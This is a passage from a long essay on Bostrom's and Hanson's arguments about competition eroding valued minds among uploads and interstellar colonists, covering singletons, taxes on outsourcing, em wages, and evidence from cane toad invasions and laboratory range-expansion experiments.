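Bostrom argues that being fitter would not make the winners deserve the world's resources. If a plague killed every mammal, he says, nobody would think its victory was good. He also rejects the idea that the outcome is unavoidable, since evolutionary theory doesn't rule out people changing the conditions under which they evolve. They could try to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising or change which traits succeed.

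Prevention is close to what Finney had in mind for daughter colonies. Bostrom thinks the hard part is that even a perfect copy can change as it grows up, learns, enhances itself, combines modules or meets new ideas. Copying accurately is easier, since engineers could check each upload against the original before running it, and could encrypt a replicator's instructions so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it. He suggests a safety pact as one safeguard against later changes, in which an agent gives trusted friends, or an earlier copy of itself, the power to undo changes it would not have approved of beforehand. But to rule out all harmful changes, a society might have to ban experiments, enhancement and social reform, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

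The starting population is also a problem, because some people alive today would gladly upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Even if no new variant arose, their copies would eventually predominate, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way of removing such people beforehand. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as a complete solution, though he would still use it in particular cases, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

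### Taxing outsourcers and subsidizing eudaemonic minds

The remaining option is to change what succeeds. Bostrom denies that this would mean propping up the weak, because who counts as strong already depends partly on laws, institutions and attitudes. It also wouldn't mean eliminating all non-eudaemonic agents, since many would be harmless or useful to eudaemonic ones. Only those that reduced the room available to eudaemonic agents would be a threat.

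A ban on outsourcing would often rule out the most efficient way to get things done. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic agents. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

A small tax might be enough to preserve the eudaemonic group's share of wealth. Suppose that group's wealth grows at 4% a year and the faster group's at 5%, and that a government moves a fraction t of the faster group's wealth to the eudaemonic group every year. If the eudaemonic group holds a share e of all wealth, its wealth grows at 4% + t(1 − e)/e, while the faster group's grows at 5% − t. The two rates are equal when t is e times 1%. To keep the eudaemonic group's share at a tenth indefinitely, the government would need to tax the faster group's wealth at 0.1% a year, and both groups'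 wealth would then grow at 4.9%.

It may seem that no tax is necessary, since people who value art and leisure can pay for them out of their own pockets. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that markets would be enough:

- **Imperfect property rights.** Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others in a coup, or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but since they would be less productive, he expects that they would lose more than they gained. And nobody yet owns the resources of space.
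- **Drifting values.** Some eudaemonic agents, or their children, will lose their taste for anything but growth. Unless at least as many convert in the other direction, the eudaemonic population leaks away even if nobody robs it.
- **Free riding.** Suppose a million people would each pay 100 to ensure that minds like theirs exist in the far future, and a fund that costs each of them 10 would achieve it. Anyone who keeps the 10 shrinks the fund by only a millionth. If they all reason this way, there is no fund, although every one of them wanted it.

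The free-riding problem has the same structure as Hardin's pasture, and an ordinary government could solve it by collecting the 10. Leakage is harder to stop, because the people who have changed don't regret it. A subsidy can offset the leak by making the eudaemonic population grow faster, but a steady leak requires a larger tax than the one calculated above.

### Why one country couldn't do it alone

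A country that taxes its most productive members grows more slowly than one that doesn't. Bostrom argues that selection would therefore return, this time among countries instead of individuals. Countries that cared only about output would pull ahead, and the eudaemonic ones would have to abandon their policies or face decline and perhaps extinction. At the same growth rates, a taxing country would quickly fall behind a rival that grows at 5%.

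| Share of wealth kept by eudaemonic agents | Yearly tax on the faster group's wealth | Country's growth | Years until its size relative to the rival halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 145 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 730 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 4.99% | 7,300 |

A country with modest ambitions would have centuries to find a better solution. But Bostrom warns that the long run could arrive quickly in a world of uploads. If the rival's economy doubled every month instead of every 14 years, and the other rates rose in proportion, the 145 years in the table would shrink to about ten months. A country that foresaw this might also cut back on eudaemonic activities immediately, so the damage could begin before any rival had overtaken it.

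The remedy therefore has to cover everyone who could compete. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

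A singleton can also take forms other than a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules almost unnoticed. Another is a moral code whose followers favor one another. Once enough agents follow it and can detect cheaters, the rest may find it in their interest to join. Even a world in which all advanced cultures shared the same basic values would count.

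In space, a singleton could give every colonizer a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. Bostrom suggests that it could postpone wide expansion until it knew how to do this reliably. No colonist would then leave early and become the first "sooner" on Hanson's frontier. *Existential Risks* adds that a colonization race or an evolutionary decline may be impossible to stop once it is under way, so people may have to prevent it from starting.

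### Where the inference could fail

Bostrom allows that a single country could keep its eudaemonic policies if they also maximized its productivity. Curious, rested or contented minds might work better, and then competition would spread their way of life. He offers no evidence against this, and says there is no strong reason either for or against the assumption that the default course is bad. This exception is narrow, however, because a rival could adopt only as much leisure as raises productivity and drop the rest.

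The argument also holds only if faster growth lets a country conquer a slower one, or at least gain something the slower country would otherwise have had. Every country in the table keeps growing, so one that falls far behind dies out only if its rival can take what it has. If defending territory took far fewer resources than seizing it, a eudaemonic country could last indefinitely without a world order, although it would still miss out on unclaimed resources. Assadi discusses such a defensive advantage, alongside world government and strong global coordination, in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*.

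Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives a reason to doubt that the threat of retaliation would provide this protection. It describes groups of related uploads whose members willingly die for the group's aims. Suppose such a group could destroy another country in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of its members. Ordinary people would find those odds terrible, but the group could soon make replacements, so the loss would be much like the routine deletion of copies.

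Selection among countries is also weaker than selection among bacteria if there are only a few countries. Three great powers might all happen to subsidize eudaemonic minds, and then selection would have no variation to act on. If each is tempted to cut its subsidy to get ahead, but would rather that none did, they are in a negative-sum race that a treaty could end. A power that valued growth for its own sake would be much harder to satisfy.

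Bostrom could answer that a lasting treaty of this kind would itself be a singleton, since he includes a "stable alliance of leading powers" as one possible form. That makes his conclusion easier to accept but also less informative. In *What is a Singleton?* he writes that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and naturally only something with that ability could solve one. But a singleton must also be able to defeat any challenge to itself. A treaty that worked for a thousand years but couldn't have stopped a determined rebel would not be a singleton, and the argument doesn't show that such a treaty would be useless.

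Even an outright war for resources might not destroy the eudaemonic agents. In a section titled "Detour", Bostrom notes that when two species depend on the same resources, the less efficient one usually dies out, but that plants and animals can't negotiate. The war would probably be between mixed alliances of eudaemonic and other agents, rather than between the two groups. These alliances would compete for members, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to one, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives. Eudaemonic agents who joined the eventual winners on good terms would then be safe from that point on.

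So a world without a singleton could reach a tolerable outcome on its own, as long as nobody first used a weapon that killed everyone. Bostrom answers that the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, and that people could create one with less waste by agreeing to it beforehand. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that unregulated competition need not destroy everything valuable. How many eudaemonic agents survived would depend on what they could offer an alliance when it was recruiting, and the least productive might have little to offer.

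Shulman describes how binding commitments of this kind might work. Two states that distrust each other could staff a joint inspection team with copies of minds that each side trusts. Every inspector could raise a public alarm, and the states would regularly restore the team from an earlier saved copy so that it couldn't carry secrets home or drift from its original loyalties. With more members, the scheme could grow into a global singleton. But Shulman worries that competition might change the uploads' values before they build it.

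Hanson doubted that shared values would bring so much. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that successful organisms and organizations enforce loyalty on small scales but achieve much less of it on large ones. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and it may take a lot of resources to keep their values from diverging. Restoring every copy from one saved version would also erase much of what the copies had learned. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains from coordination while using fewer resources.

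This is a good objection to the idea that evolution naturally leads to one world-sized agent. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because property rights need an enforcer. A single system that enforces them everywhere is close to a minimal singleton, while competing powers that enforce them each have a reason to favour whatever makes them grow.

### The risk of a bad singleton

A singleton powerful enough to protect eudaemonic life could also suppress it. When one state adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom acknowledges that these protections would disappear under a bad singleton, since "all the eggs are in one basket". A good one could keep some of them by maintaining a variety of societies within it. A singleton would also bring extra bureaucracy, and a group that tried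 to establish one by force might start a war.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson worries that stronger government would reduce competition and therefore reduce the cultural evolution that keeps societies adapted.

In 2002 Bostrom had listed a repressive world government among the existential risks, alongside evolutionary decline. Such a government might be stable and permit only a small part of the good the future could contain. The two dangers require opposite precautions, because a singleton strong enough to stop evolution from going wrong may also be too strong for anyone to correct.

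Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, given the long trend from bands to chiefdoms, states and international institutions. He wrote in 2004 that whether anyone should already be working towards one was a separate question, since doing so might reduce some risks but make a permanent global tyranny more likely.

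## 2008: Hanson's hardscrabble frontier and the regions behind it

In space, Bostrom's remedy works only if the singleton exists before any colonists get beyond its reach. Ten years after Hanson's first model of the race, his essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described when the chance to create a singleton in time would begin and end. The essay, a chapter in the 2008 collection *Year Million* about the far future, explains mostly in words how colonists near the edge of the wave might live a million years from now.

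A hardscrabble life is a tough one without luxuries. Hanson's spelling, "hardscrapple", refers to scrapple, a dish made from what remains of a pig after the ham and sausage. The colonists are "rapacious" because they take whatever helps them launch quickly and don't care what condition they leave an oasis in.

Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, which he thinks would be a very good result for a forecast this distant. Early humans doubled in number about every 250,000 years and farmers about every thousand years, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Nobody can foresee what will be invented over many more doublings, so Hanson again assumes that technology has stopped improving. He makes no guesses about the colonists' music, art or languages, and says little about what kinds of minds they will have.

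### The crucial era

A strong government could prevent the race by ensuring that all colonists have nearly the same unhurried personality, which is close to what Finney had in mind in 2000. The outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during what Hanson calls a "crucial era", which begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible.

Early in this era, rebels gain little by leaving first, because the region near Earth is still growing and inventing and can later send richer and better-equipped forces after them. This threat fades as growth and invention slow. The era ends when enough colonists with varied aims are moving away so fast that nobody behind them can threaten or reward them effectively.

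Suppose rebels advance at 4% of the speed of light, and a government takes 500 years to build a force that advances at 6%. By then the rebels are 20 light-years ahead, and the force needs another 1,000 years to catch them. If technology has stopped improving and the force also advances at 4%, it never catches them. Long-range weapons don't help much either. Someone who aims a beam at a colony ship ten light-years away sees where the ship was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive, so the ship has had 20 years to change course.

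The dangerous time is therefore when growth slows. If starships become practical long before then, a government has a long period in which it can still catch rule-breakers, but if growth slows first, even the earliest rebels may be out of reach. By Hanson's 1998 reasoning, the end of rapid growth is also when competitive colonists would choose to leave.

### Leaders, gamblers and threads

Because slower colonists have fallen behind, those at the front all live much the same way. Hanson suggests that they might still care a great deal about small differences in strategy, and that those nearest the edge would have the highest status. If even one or two lineages wanted to win above all else, only their descendants would remain at the front after enough generations of competition.

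These colonists accept heavy losses that average out across the front, but they may be more cautious about risks they all share, such as an unknown hazard throughout the region ahead. Outside the galaxy, oases probably thin out faster than dangers do, so colonists near its rim would slow down and build up resources first.

After a moderate race, those who fall behind behave much like the leaders but more randomly. An intense race leaves mostly lineages that are good at recovering from setbacks, and Hanson expects their best strategy to be a gamble.

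Suppose a landing at the front is worth 1, and its value halves for every ten light-years behind the front. A colonist 20 light-years behind can expect a landing worth 0.25. A risky new kind of seed has even chances of gaining or losing ten light-years, so the landing would be worth either 0.5 or 0.125. The average is about 0.31, which makes the gamble worth taking even though it gains no ground on average. Hanson therefore expects stragglers to give up a medium speed for a chance at a very high one, and to search for unlikely technical tricks that might bring them back to the front.

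Many of these gambles fail. As in the 1998 model, latecomers stay longer at each oasis and fall even further behind, but in the chapter they also spend resources on manoeuvring and fighting over newly occupied oases. Hanson thinks parasites and predators might also live off the colonists, but he doesn't try to work out that ecology.

An intense race might also reward cooperation. Hanson imagines a group of colonists whose descendants occupy a long "thread" of space that ends at their own patch of the front. Members of a thread keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, so crowding wastes seeds only at the thread's surface. Wider threads waste a smaller share of their seeds, since doubling a thread's width roughly halves the share of its oases that lie near the surface. Threads that perform better slowly take over more of the front.

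Threads resemble the regions of shared ancestry that Dai suggested in 1998. Hanson replied to Dai that neighbouring regions would still race each other, and that reply applies to threads too.

### Colonists who stay put

Hanson had accepted in 1999 that squatters might eventually fill the space behind the wave, and the chapter explains where they could come from. Launching seeds may leave a colony with a little capital, and any colonists who remain can then give up the race and develop their oasis. Hanson thinks some of this is likely, and that it would change the regions far behind the front from "dead and empty to lively and full". All the occupied oases would soon be well developed if a few colonists stayed at each one. It would take only a little longer if colonists stayed at only a rare few, because those oases would grow and send seeds to their deserted neighbours.

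Selection at the front disfavors colonies that leave people behind, but only weakly. Under the invented numbers used earlier for the 1998 model, if each colony left a thousandth of its resources to people who stayed, its lineage would advance about 0.01% more slowly. By the time the front had crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, the lineage would be about ten light-years behind, less than the distance one seed flies.

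The settlers would also be hard to dislodge. Hanson assumes that interstellar travel takes so many resources that even a very patient invader would use far more to conquer a moderately developed oasis than the oasis is worth. Long-range weapons might require few resources, but they would probably destroy an oasis without letting the attacker take what it contains. The first settlers could therefore repel invaders indefinitely, and the region's character would long depend on who had stopped there first. Since selection works against staying put, Hanson says the strategies of those who do stay could be "somewhat arbitrary", depending on accidents in how colonists' inclinations are encoded and how they vary.

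This considerably weakens the claim that competition erodes everything. If a wave has a radius of 10,000 light-years and its front is 100 light-years deep, the front contains only about 3% of the volume. The race determines how people live at the front, but people behind it could live in almost any way.

However, arbitrary values need not be good. Everyone who stays put descends from colonists whom the race has shaped for hundreds of thousands of years. Art and friendship would exist behind the front only if some inclination towards them had survived the race or the settlers reinvented them. A lineage could perhaps carry instructions for a better life as stored information, which need not weigh much. But hundreds of generations with no use for those instructions would have to copy them faithfully.

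Easy defence also protects an oasis only from outsiders. Residents who copy themselves quickly could still crowd out everyone else inside it, as in Bostrom's scenarios. Settlers who stop earlier can also claim more of the deserted oases nearby, which creates a small race to stop first. Hanson acknowledges that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of settlers over others, but leaves the question open.

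The account also depends on Hanson's assumption that neighbouring oases gain little by pooling their resources. On Earth, people far behind a frontier have recently competed well with those on it, and he attributes this to economies of scale. If such economies existed in space, the settled interior would be stronger relative to the frontier. But they might also make conquest profitable, because an invader could gain more from a captured oasis by combining it with the invader's other oases.

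Hanson writes that he can imagine better and worse worlds than the frontier, and that whether it repels him must depend on the realistic alternatives. He doesn't present it as either a hope or a warning.

### Copied minds on subsistence wages

Hanson had already described a hardscrabble life much closer to home. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) considers what happens to wages when people can copy themselves. In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living.

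Suppose contract lawyers earn 100,000 a year, and this upload would be content with 8,000, including the rent for a computer. As long as the wage is well above 8,000, she can borrow money to make another copy, who repays the loan from her own earnings. The copies increase the supply of lawyers until the wage falls to nearly 8,000. Lawyers who want 50,000 lose their jobs, and many of those still working are copies of one person. A few willing uploads are enough for this to happen, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high.

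The process selects for capable people "who value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed it up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay loans. But Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who make copies just because they like company would multiply at first, but lineages with the highest long-term return on their investments would eventually outcompete them. These lineages would keep any leisure that paid for itself and give up "frills" that didn't, probably including children, because copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

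Their attitude to death would change too. Suppose a copy has a small chance of earning a great deal but will probably run out of money and lose its computer. People who see that loss as dying will refuse to make the copy, and Hanson expects them to be outnumbered by people who will make it because they see the loss as like forgetting a party after drinking too much.

People who don't become uploads could still gain if they owned a share of the growing economy. Hanson therefore prefers taxing uploads to banning them, and advises people who don't want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

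*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expanded this into an account of a whole society of "ems", or brain emulations. The em economy doubles about once a month. The era lasts only one or two calendar years, but typical ems run so fast that they experience thousands of years. Both works assume that brain emulation comes before human-level AI. That order now looks unlikely, but the argument about wages requires only that capable workers be cheap to copy.

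Hanson explained why he made such detailed predictions in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, an interview with the podcaster David Wright. He said that predicting what rich creatures will do requires knowing what they want, while predicting what poor ones will do requires only knowing what they must do to survive. On this view, ems and frontier colonists are easier to predict than people fifty years from now, who will probably still be rich.

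It is less clear how poor the ems would be. The blog Bayesian Investor (2016) argued that most ems in the book live comfortably enough that they don't seem to need charity, and a commenter there estimated the typical em's income at about 10% above subsistence.

### Which preferences would win

Hanson regards today's plenty as the exception. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so income growth must slow almost to nothing. Hanson expects population to catch up with income and most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

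This is Malthus's conclusion, but Hanson adds that wealth now protects people from the consequences of their beliefs and values. They can have few children, or pay for medicine that doesn't make them healthier, and still live long and happily. He suggests that our descendants may remember our era as the "dreamtime", when delusions had more influence on history than ever before or since. They may also remember it for a few coordination choices that permanently changed their options.

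One reader replied that people in charge would restrict reproduction wherever it caused them problems, and that other parts of the universe might contain creatures with no desire to reproduce. But Hanson had already made an exception for strong controls, and creatures that didn't want to reproduce would need protection from those that did. In a 2024 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson admitted that he hadn't thought much about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

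In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), Hanson considers what selection would eventually make people want. Bostrom had suggested that people might come to want descendants for their own sake, and Hanson gives a reason: when conditions change, a creature that simply knew it wanted more descendants could better work out how to get them. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, though he has long been used to the idea.

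Hanson thinks this would hold under any form of government that leaves room for selection. If mobs enforced social norms, selection would favour people who pleased mobs as a means to having descendants. In a democracy, it would favour those who gained influence over the rules about reproduction. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution, and he doesn't think the benefits would justify the drawbacks. In a note added the same day, however, he allows that there may be several equilibria, and that in one of them maximizing reproduction might also serve other things people value. The conditions for that equilibrium could be hard to maintain over a long time.

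This prediction seems to conflict with the idea that colonists who stay put have arbitrary values. Both could be right if selection among those colonists nearly stopped. Once others hold every oasis and none is worth attacking, a settler who wants a million descendants can only put them at home. The outcome then depends on whether the people who run each oasis limit copying there. Where they don't, the 2021 argument applies to the residents.

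### Whether such lives are worth living

Hanson thinks frontier colonists could find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives, and that our distant descendants will be basically happy even near subsistence. Ems also need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and they can spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings. Since nearly all of them are poor, poverty doesn't carry the low status it does in a rich society. He also points out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, and he asks readers to see the em world as its typical residents would.

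The publisher's description of the book says that to most ems "it seems good to be an em", which is some evidence that they wouldn't be miserable. But competition has selected them for valuing hard lives, so their contentment is weaker evidence about whether they have lost anything worth having.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that they would even be content. In a critique of the book for Econlib (2016), he asked why the owners of ems wouldn't use pain and the threat of death to make them work. In a second piece for Econlib (2016), Caplan quotes Hanson's reply that most people in history have not been slaves, even under strong competition, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work.

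Caplan responded that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and produced a bomb quickly under threat of death. Owners would also know how productive each copy could be, so they could set harsh quotas without killing good workers by mistake. The Soviet case is weak evidence, since the scientists may have had other reasons to work hard. But Caplan is right that much depends on whether ems can leave. Hanson had warned in 1994 that pirates might steal a copy of an upload and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

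The main reply to Hanson's optimism, which doesn't depend on cruelty, is that employers could change what ems feel. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that simulated stimulants could keep a worker's mind from ever wandering, and that an employer with access to the brain's reward centre could make the worker want nothing but the task. Alexander isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

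Alexander compares this with an "Ascended Economy", an idea he draws from the philosopher Nick Land. In it, a battery company replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines because each change is profitable. Banks then replace its human shareholders, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies rather than into family cars. Eventually companies trade only with each other, and the economy keeps growing although nobody benefits. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that world and one full of altered ems.

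In his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. Love and sex help people form relationships, which often matter more to a career than finishing the next task. Hanson adds that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, including Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a full-time job. If their lives have value, the lives of similar ems could too.

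That is a good argument against the idea that the best worker is a drugged one, but it gives us reason to expect human traits to survive only as long as they are profitable. A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry, so the incentive to trim those traits would be strong. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances.

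## What expanding animal and plant populations show about frontiers

Nobody can observe ems or colony ships to check Hanson's predictions, but biologists have watched toads, beetles and weeds spread into new territory, over decades in the wild and over a few generations in the laboratory. Their results bear on the central claim of the 1998 model, that whoever advances fastest while still replacing themselves will end up at the edge. These biologists weren't testing Hanson's model and don't compare their plants and animals with space colonists, so the comparison is only an analogy.

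### How fast movers come to breed with each other

Suppose 1,000 toads leave a pond. Half inherit a tendency to travel 10 km in a year, and half a tendency to travel 20 km. A year later, the toads 20 km out are all fast, so they can find only fast mates. Their young also vary in speed, and the fastest will be farthest out the following year. This would happen even if fast toads had half as many young as slow ones, as long as the fast toads had enough to replace themselves.

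Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call this process "spatial sorting", though they don't claim to have thought of it first. Unlike in ordinary natural selection, a trait that speeds up travel accumulates at the edge regardless of its effect on survival or reproduction. Hanson's model works the same way, since a lineage can multiply quickly and still vanish from the edge.

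Natural selection often favours fast movers too. The first toads to arrive somewhere have more food and fewer rivals, so they may have more young.

### Cane toads in Australia

In 1935, people brought 101 cane toads to Queensland, hoping they would eat the beetles in the sugar cane. According to the Australian Research Council's *Faster, stronger, longer*, the toads' range expanded by about 10 km a year from the 1940s to the 1960s, and later by more than 50 km a year.

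Phillips, Brown and colleagues measured every toad they met at a site east of Darwin during the ten months the invasion front took to pass. Their paper *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (2006), quoted in a University of Waikato blog post, reports that longer-legged toads arrived first. The correlation between leg length and order of arrival was −0.34 across 552 toads, so leg length accounted for only about 12% of the variation in order of arrival. Live Science reported that the first arrivals' legs were up to 6% longer than average.

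The toads' behaviour differed much more than their leg length. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that toads in long-settled areas moved less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front moved more than 200. In *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) found that toads at the front have more endurance but don't hop faster. Radio-tracking showed that they also move more often and in straighter lines.

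To test whether growing up in western Australia had made these toads restless, Shine's research group bred toads from different regions in captivity, raised the young and released them with radio transmitters. Team Bufo's *Cane toad evolution*, the group's own account, says the young of front toads travelled far while those of Queensland toads stayed put. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* found that toads in their native range are fairly sedentary too, so the front toads had changed, rather than the Queensland toads slowing down.

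The toads met drier country as they moved west, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the race from those of the landscape. A 2026 genetic study, *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses*, compared toads from wet and dry places in both Australia and their native range. Different genetic markers stood out in the two ranges, which suggests that Australian conditions have also shaped the toads. Some differences between eastern and western toads may therefore have little to do with being at a front.

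Still, the toads make one of Hanson's assumptions more plausible. His model requires inherited differences that selection can build on, and the descendants of 101 toads had enough such differences to change a great deal in about 70 generations.

### What speed did to the toads

Dispersing quickly seems to be hard on a toad's body. Brown, Shilton and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion, stress, and spinal arthritis in cane toads*, found severe spinal arthritis in about 10% of large adults. It was more common in toads that were big, had long legs and moved often. Team Bufo reports that arthritic toads took shorter hops and were probably in a lot of pain, yet travelled as far as healthy ones.

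Another team questioned whether speed was to blame. Bower, Yasumiba and colleagues examined 2,415 toads over five years for *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape* (2018). They found that body size predicted the disease and, in their wider sample, linked it to hot climates rather than fast dispersal. The two teams then reanalysed the data together in *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* (Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019). They concluded that both explanations were partly right, since arthritis was more common in the tropics and in populations founded by fast-moving toads.

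Reproduction may suffer as well. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from an area near Darwin over three years, starting three years after the first toads arrived. Toads with longer legs tended to have smaller ovaries or testes for their weight, but leg length explained less than 2% of the variation.

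The arthritic toads are perhaps the closest animal parallel to value erosion, because selection for speed can favour toads that keep moving even if their bodies hurt. But the front may not influence a place for long. During those three years, the females' legs became shorter relative to their bodies, and the males developed more of the features that go with breeding. Kelehear and Shine can't tell how much of this was evolution and how much was a response to increased crowding.

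*After the games are over* (Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips, 2016) models what happens behind the front of an expanding population with two types of animal, one of which disperses 20% more strongly. If the types are otherwise equal, the fast type's head start keeps it more common than it was at the beginning. If the fast type also has a disadvantage, such as growing 20% more slowly, the slow type soon replaces it everywhere.

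This matters for Hanson's 2008 claim that a settled region's character would depend for a long time on who stopped there first. Slow toads can move in among the fast ones and outbreed them, but Hanson's settlers can keep newcomers out. Habits favored by the race to expand might therefore last much longer among settlers than among toads. A return to slower ways would have to come from the settlers themselves.

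### Switching evolution off in the laboratory

The toad invasion happened only once, and its front might have sped up for reasons other than evolution. In 2016 and 2017, three groups published experiments comparing spreading populations with others in which they had blocked evolution.

In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) grew thale cress, a small weed, in 80 rows of pots. Each row started with equal numbers of 14 genetic types. The plants fertilize themselves, so their offspring are nearly identical to them. In half the rows, the seeds that landed in each pot grew into the next generation. In the other half, the researchers replaced every seedling with a random one from the original mix. This kept the number of plants in each pot the same but removed any effect of evolution. Some rows had no gaps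 between pots, and others had gaps of up to 12 times the average distance a seed travels.

Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread along rows of connected Petri dishes containing black-eyed peas. After each round of movement, they shuffled the beetles among the dishes in half the rows. Each dish kept its numbers of males and females, but a beetle that had travelled far was no more likely than any other to breed at the front. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used almost the same method with flour beetles.

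| Experiment | Generations | Extra distance with evolution | Effect of evolution on differences between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, no gaps | 6 | 11% | Smaller differences |
| Williams and colleagues, widest gaps | 6 | 200% | Smaller differences |
| Ochocki and Miller | 10 | 8.9% | Variance 41 times as large |
| Weiss-Lehman and colleagues | 8 | 6% | Variance almost doubled |

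The 11% difference in continuous habitat was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06). Evolution made only a small difference to speed there over these few generations, even though the plants at the front had changed considerably.

The rows with gaps are a better analogy for space, where oases are far apart. A pot usually had to fill with plants before a seed would reach the next pot, much as Hanson's colonies grow until they can launch hundreds of seeds. Evolving plants spread three times as far as the others across the widest gaps, so selection might matter much more on an interstellar frontier than the beetle results suggest. Selection also favoured plants that competed well in crowded pots, whether or not the rows had gaps.

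The plant and beetle experiments gave conflicting results for variability. Most of the evolving bean beetle rows spread faster than most of the shuffled ones, but the two slowest rows were also evolving ones. Ochocki and Miller suggest that the results differ because the species reproduce differently. When plants in effect copy themselves, the fastest type tends to take over every front. Beetles mix their genes when they mate, and chance gives each front a different mixture.

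### Harmful mutations at the edge

The bean beetle fronts varied so much partly because one or two beetles often founded a new dish. Suppose a tenth of the copies of a gene in a beetle population are a harmful version. Each beetle carries two copies, so a founding pair carries four, and the chance that at least two of the four are harmful is about 5%. The harmful version would then make up at least half the copies in the new dish at the start, and the next dish's founders would probably come from that dish. With 100 founders, a jump from a tenth to half would practically never happen.

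Biologists call this "gene surfing", because a gene can ride the front without helping its carriers. They call the harmful mutations that build up this way the population's "expansion load". A frontier may therefore be full of whatever the first arrivals happened to carry rather than the best strategies.

The flour beetles may be an example of expansion load. After eight generations, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues bred beetles from the edge and tested their young, which left uncrowded dishes 92% more often than the young of beetles from the starting area. But their growth rate was 9.9% lower than that of the shuffled beetles. If moving more had simply left less energy for breeding, the most mobile populations should have grown the slowest, and there was almost no sign of this. Expansion load fits better, though the researchers did not examine the beetles' genes. The fronts still moved faster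 on average because the extra mobility outweighed the slower growth.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *The Demographic History of Populations and Genomic Imprinting* (2025) studied *Arabidopsis lyrata*, a relative of thale cress that spread across parts of North America after the last ice age. Among populations that don't fertilize themselves, those at the edge of the range had a higher estimated load of harmful mutations than those at the core. But the 2025 review *Genomic investigations of successful invasions* found only two studies in its database that suggested a load in invaders. Selection can remove harmful mutations, newcomers can dilute them, and rare ones may not be carried to the new range. *Local Selection Shaped the Diversity of European Maize Landraces* (2025) found that the load in maize fell slightly with distance from where the crop probably entered Europe,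 although farmers' choice of seed may have affected this.

So expansion load is possible but not a general rule. *Living on the Edge* (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on invasion fronts, describes three possible outcomes. The front may advance rapidly if spatial sorting and the mixing of populations prevail, it may stall because of harmful mutations and trade-offs, or the population at the edge may die out. The review also cites studies in which invading fish and crayfish were no more aggressive at the front than elsewhere, and sometimes less, so fronts don't all favour the same temperament.

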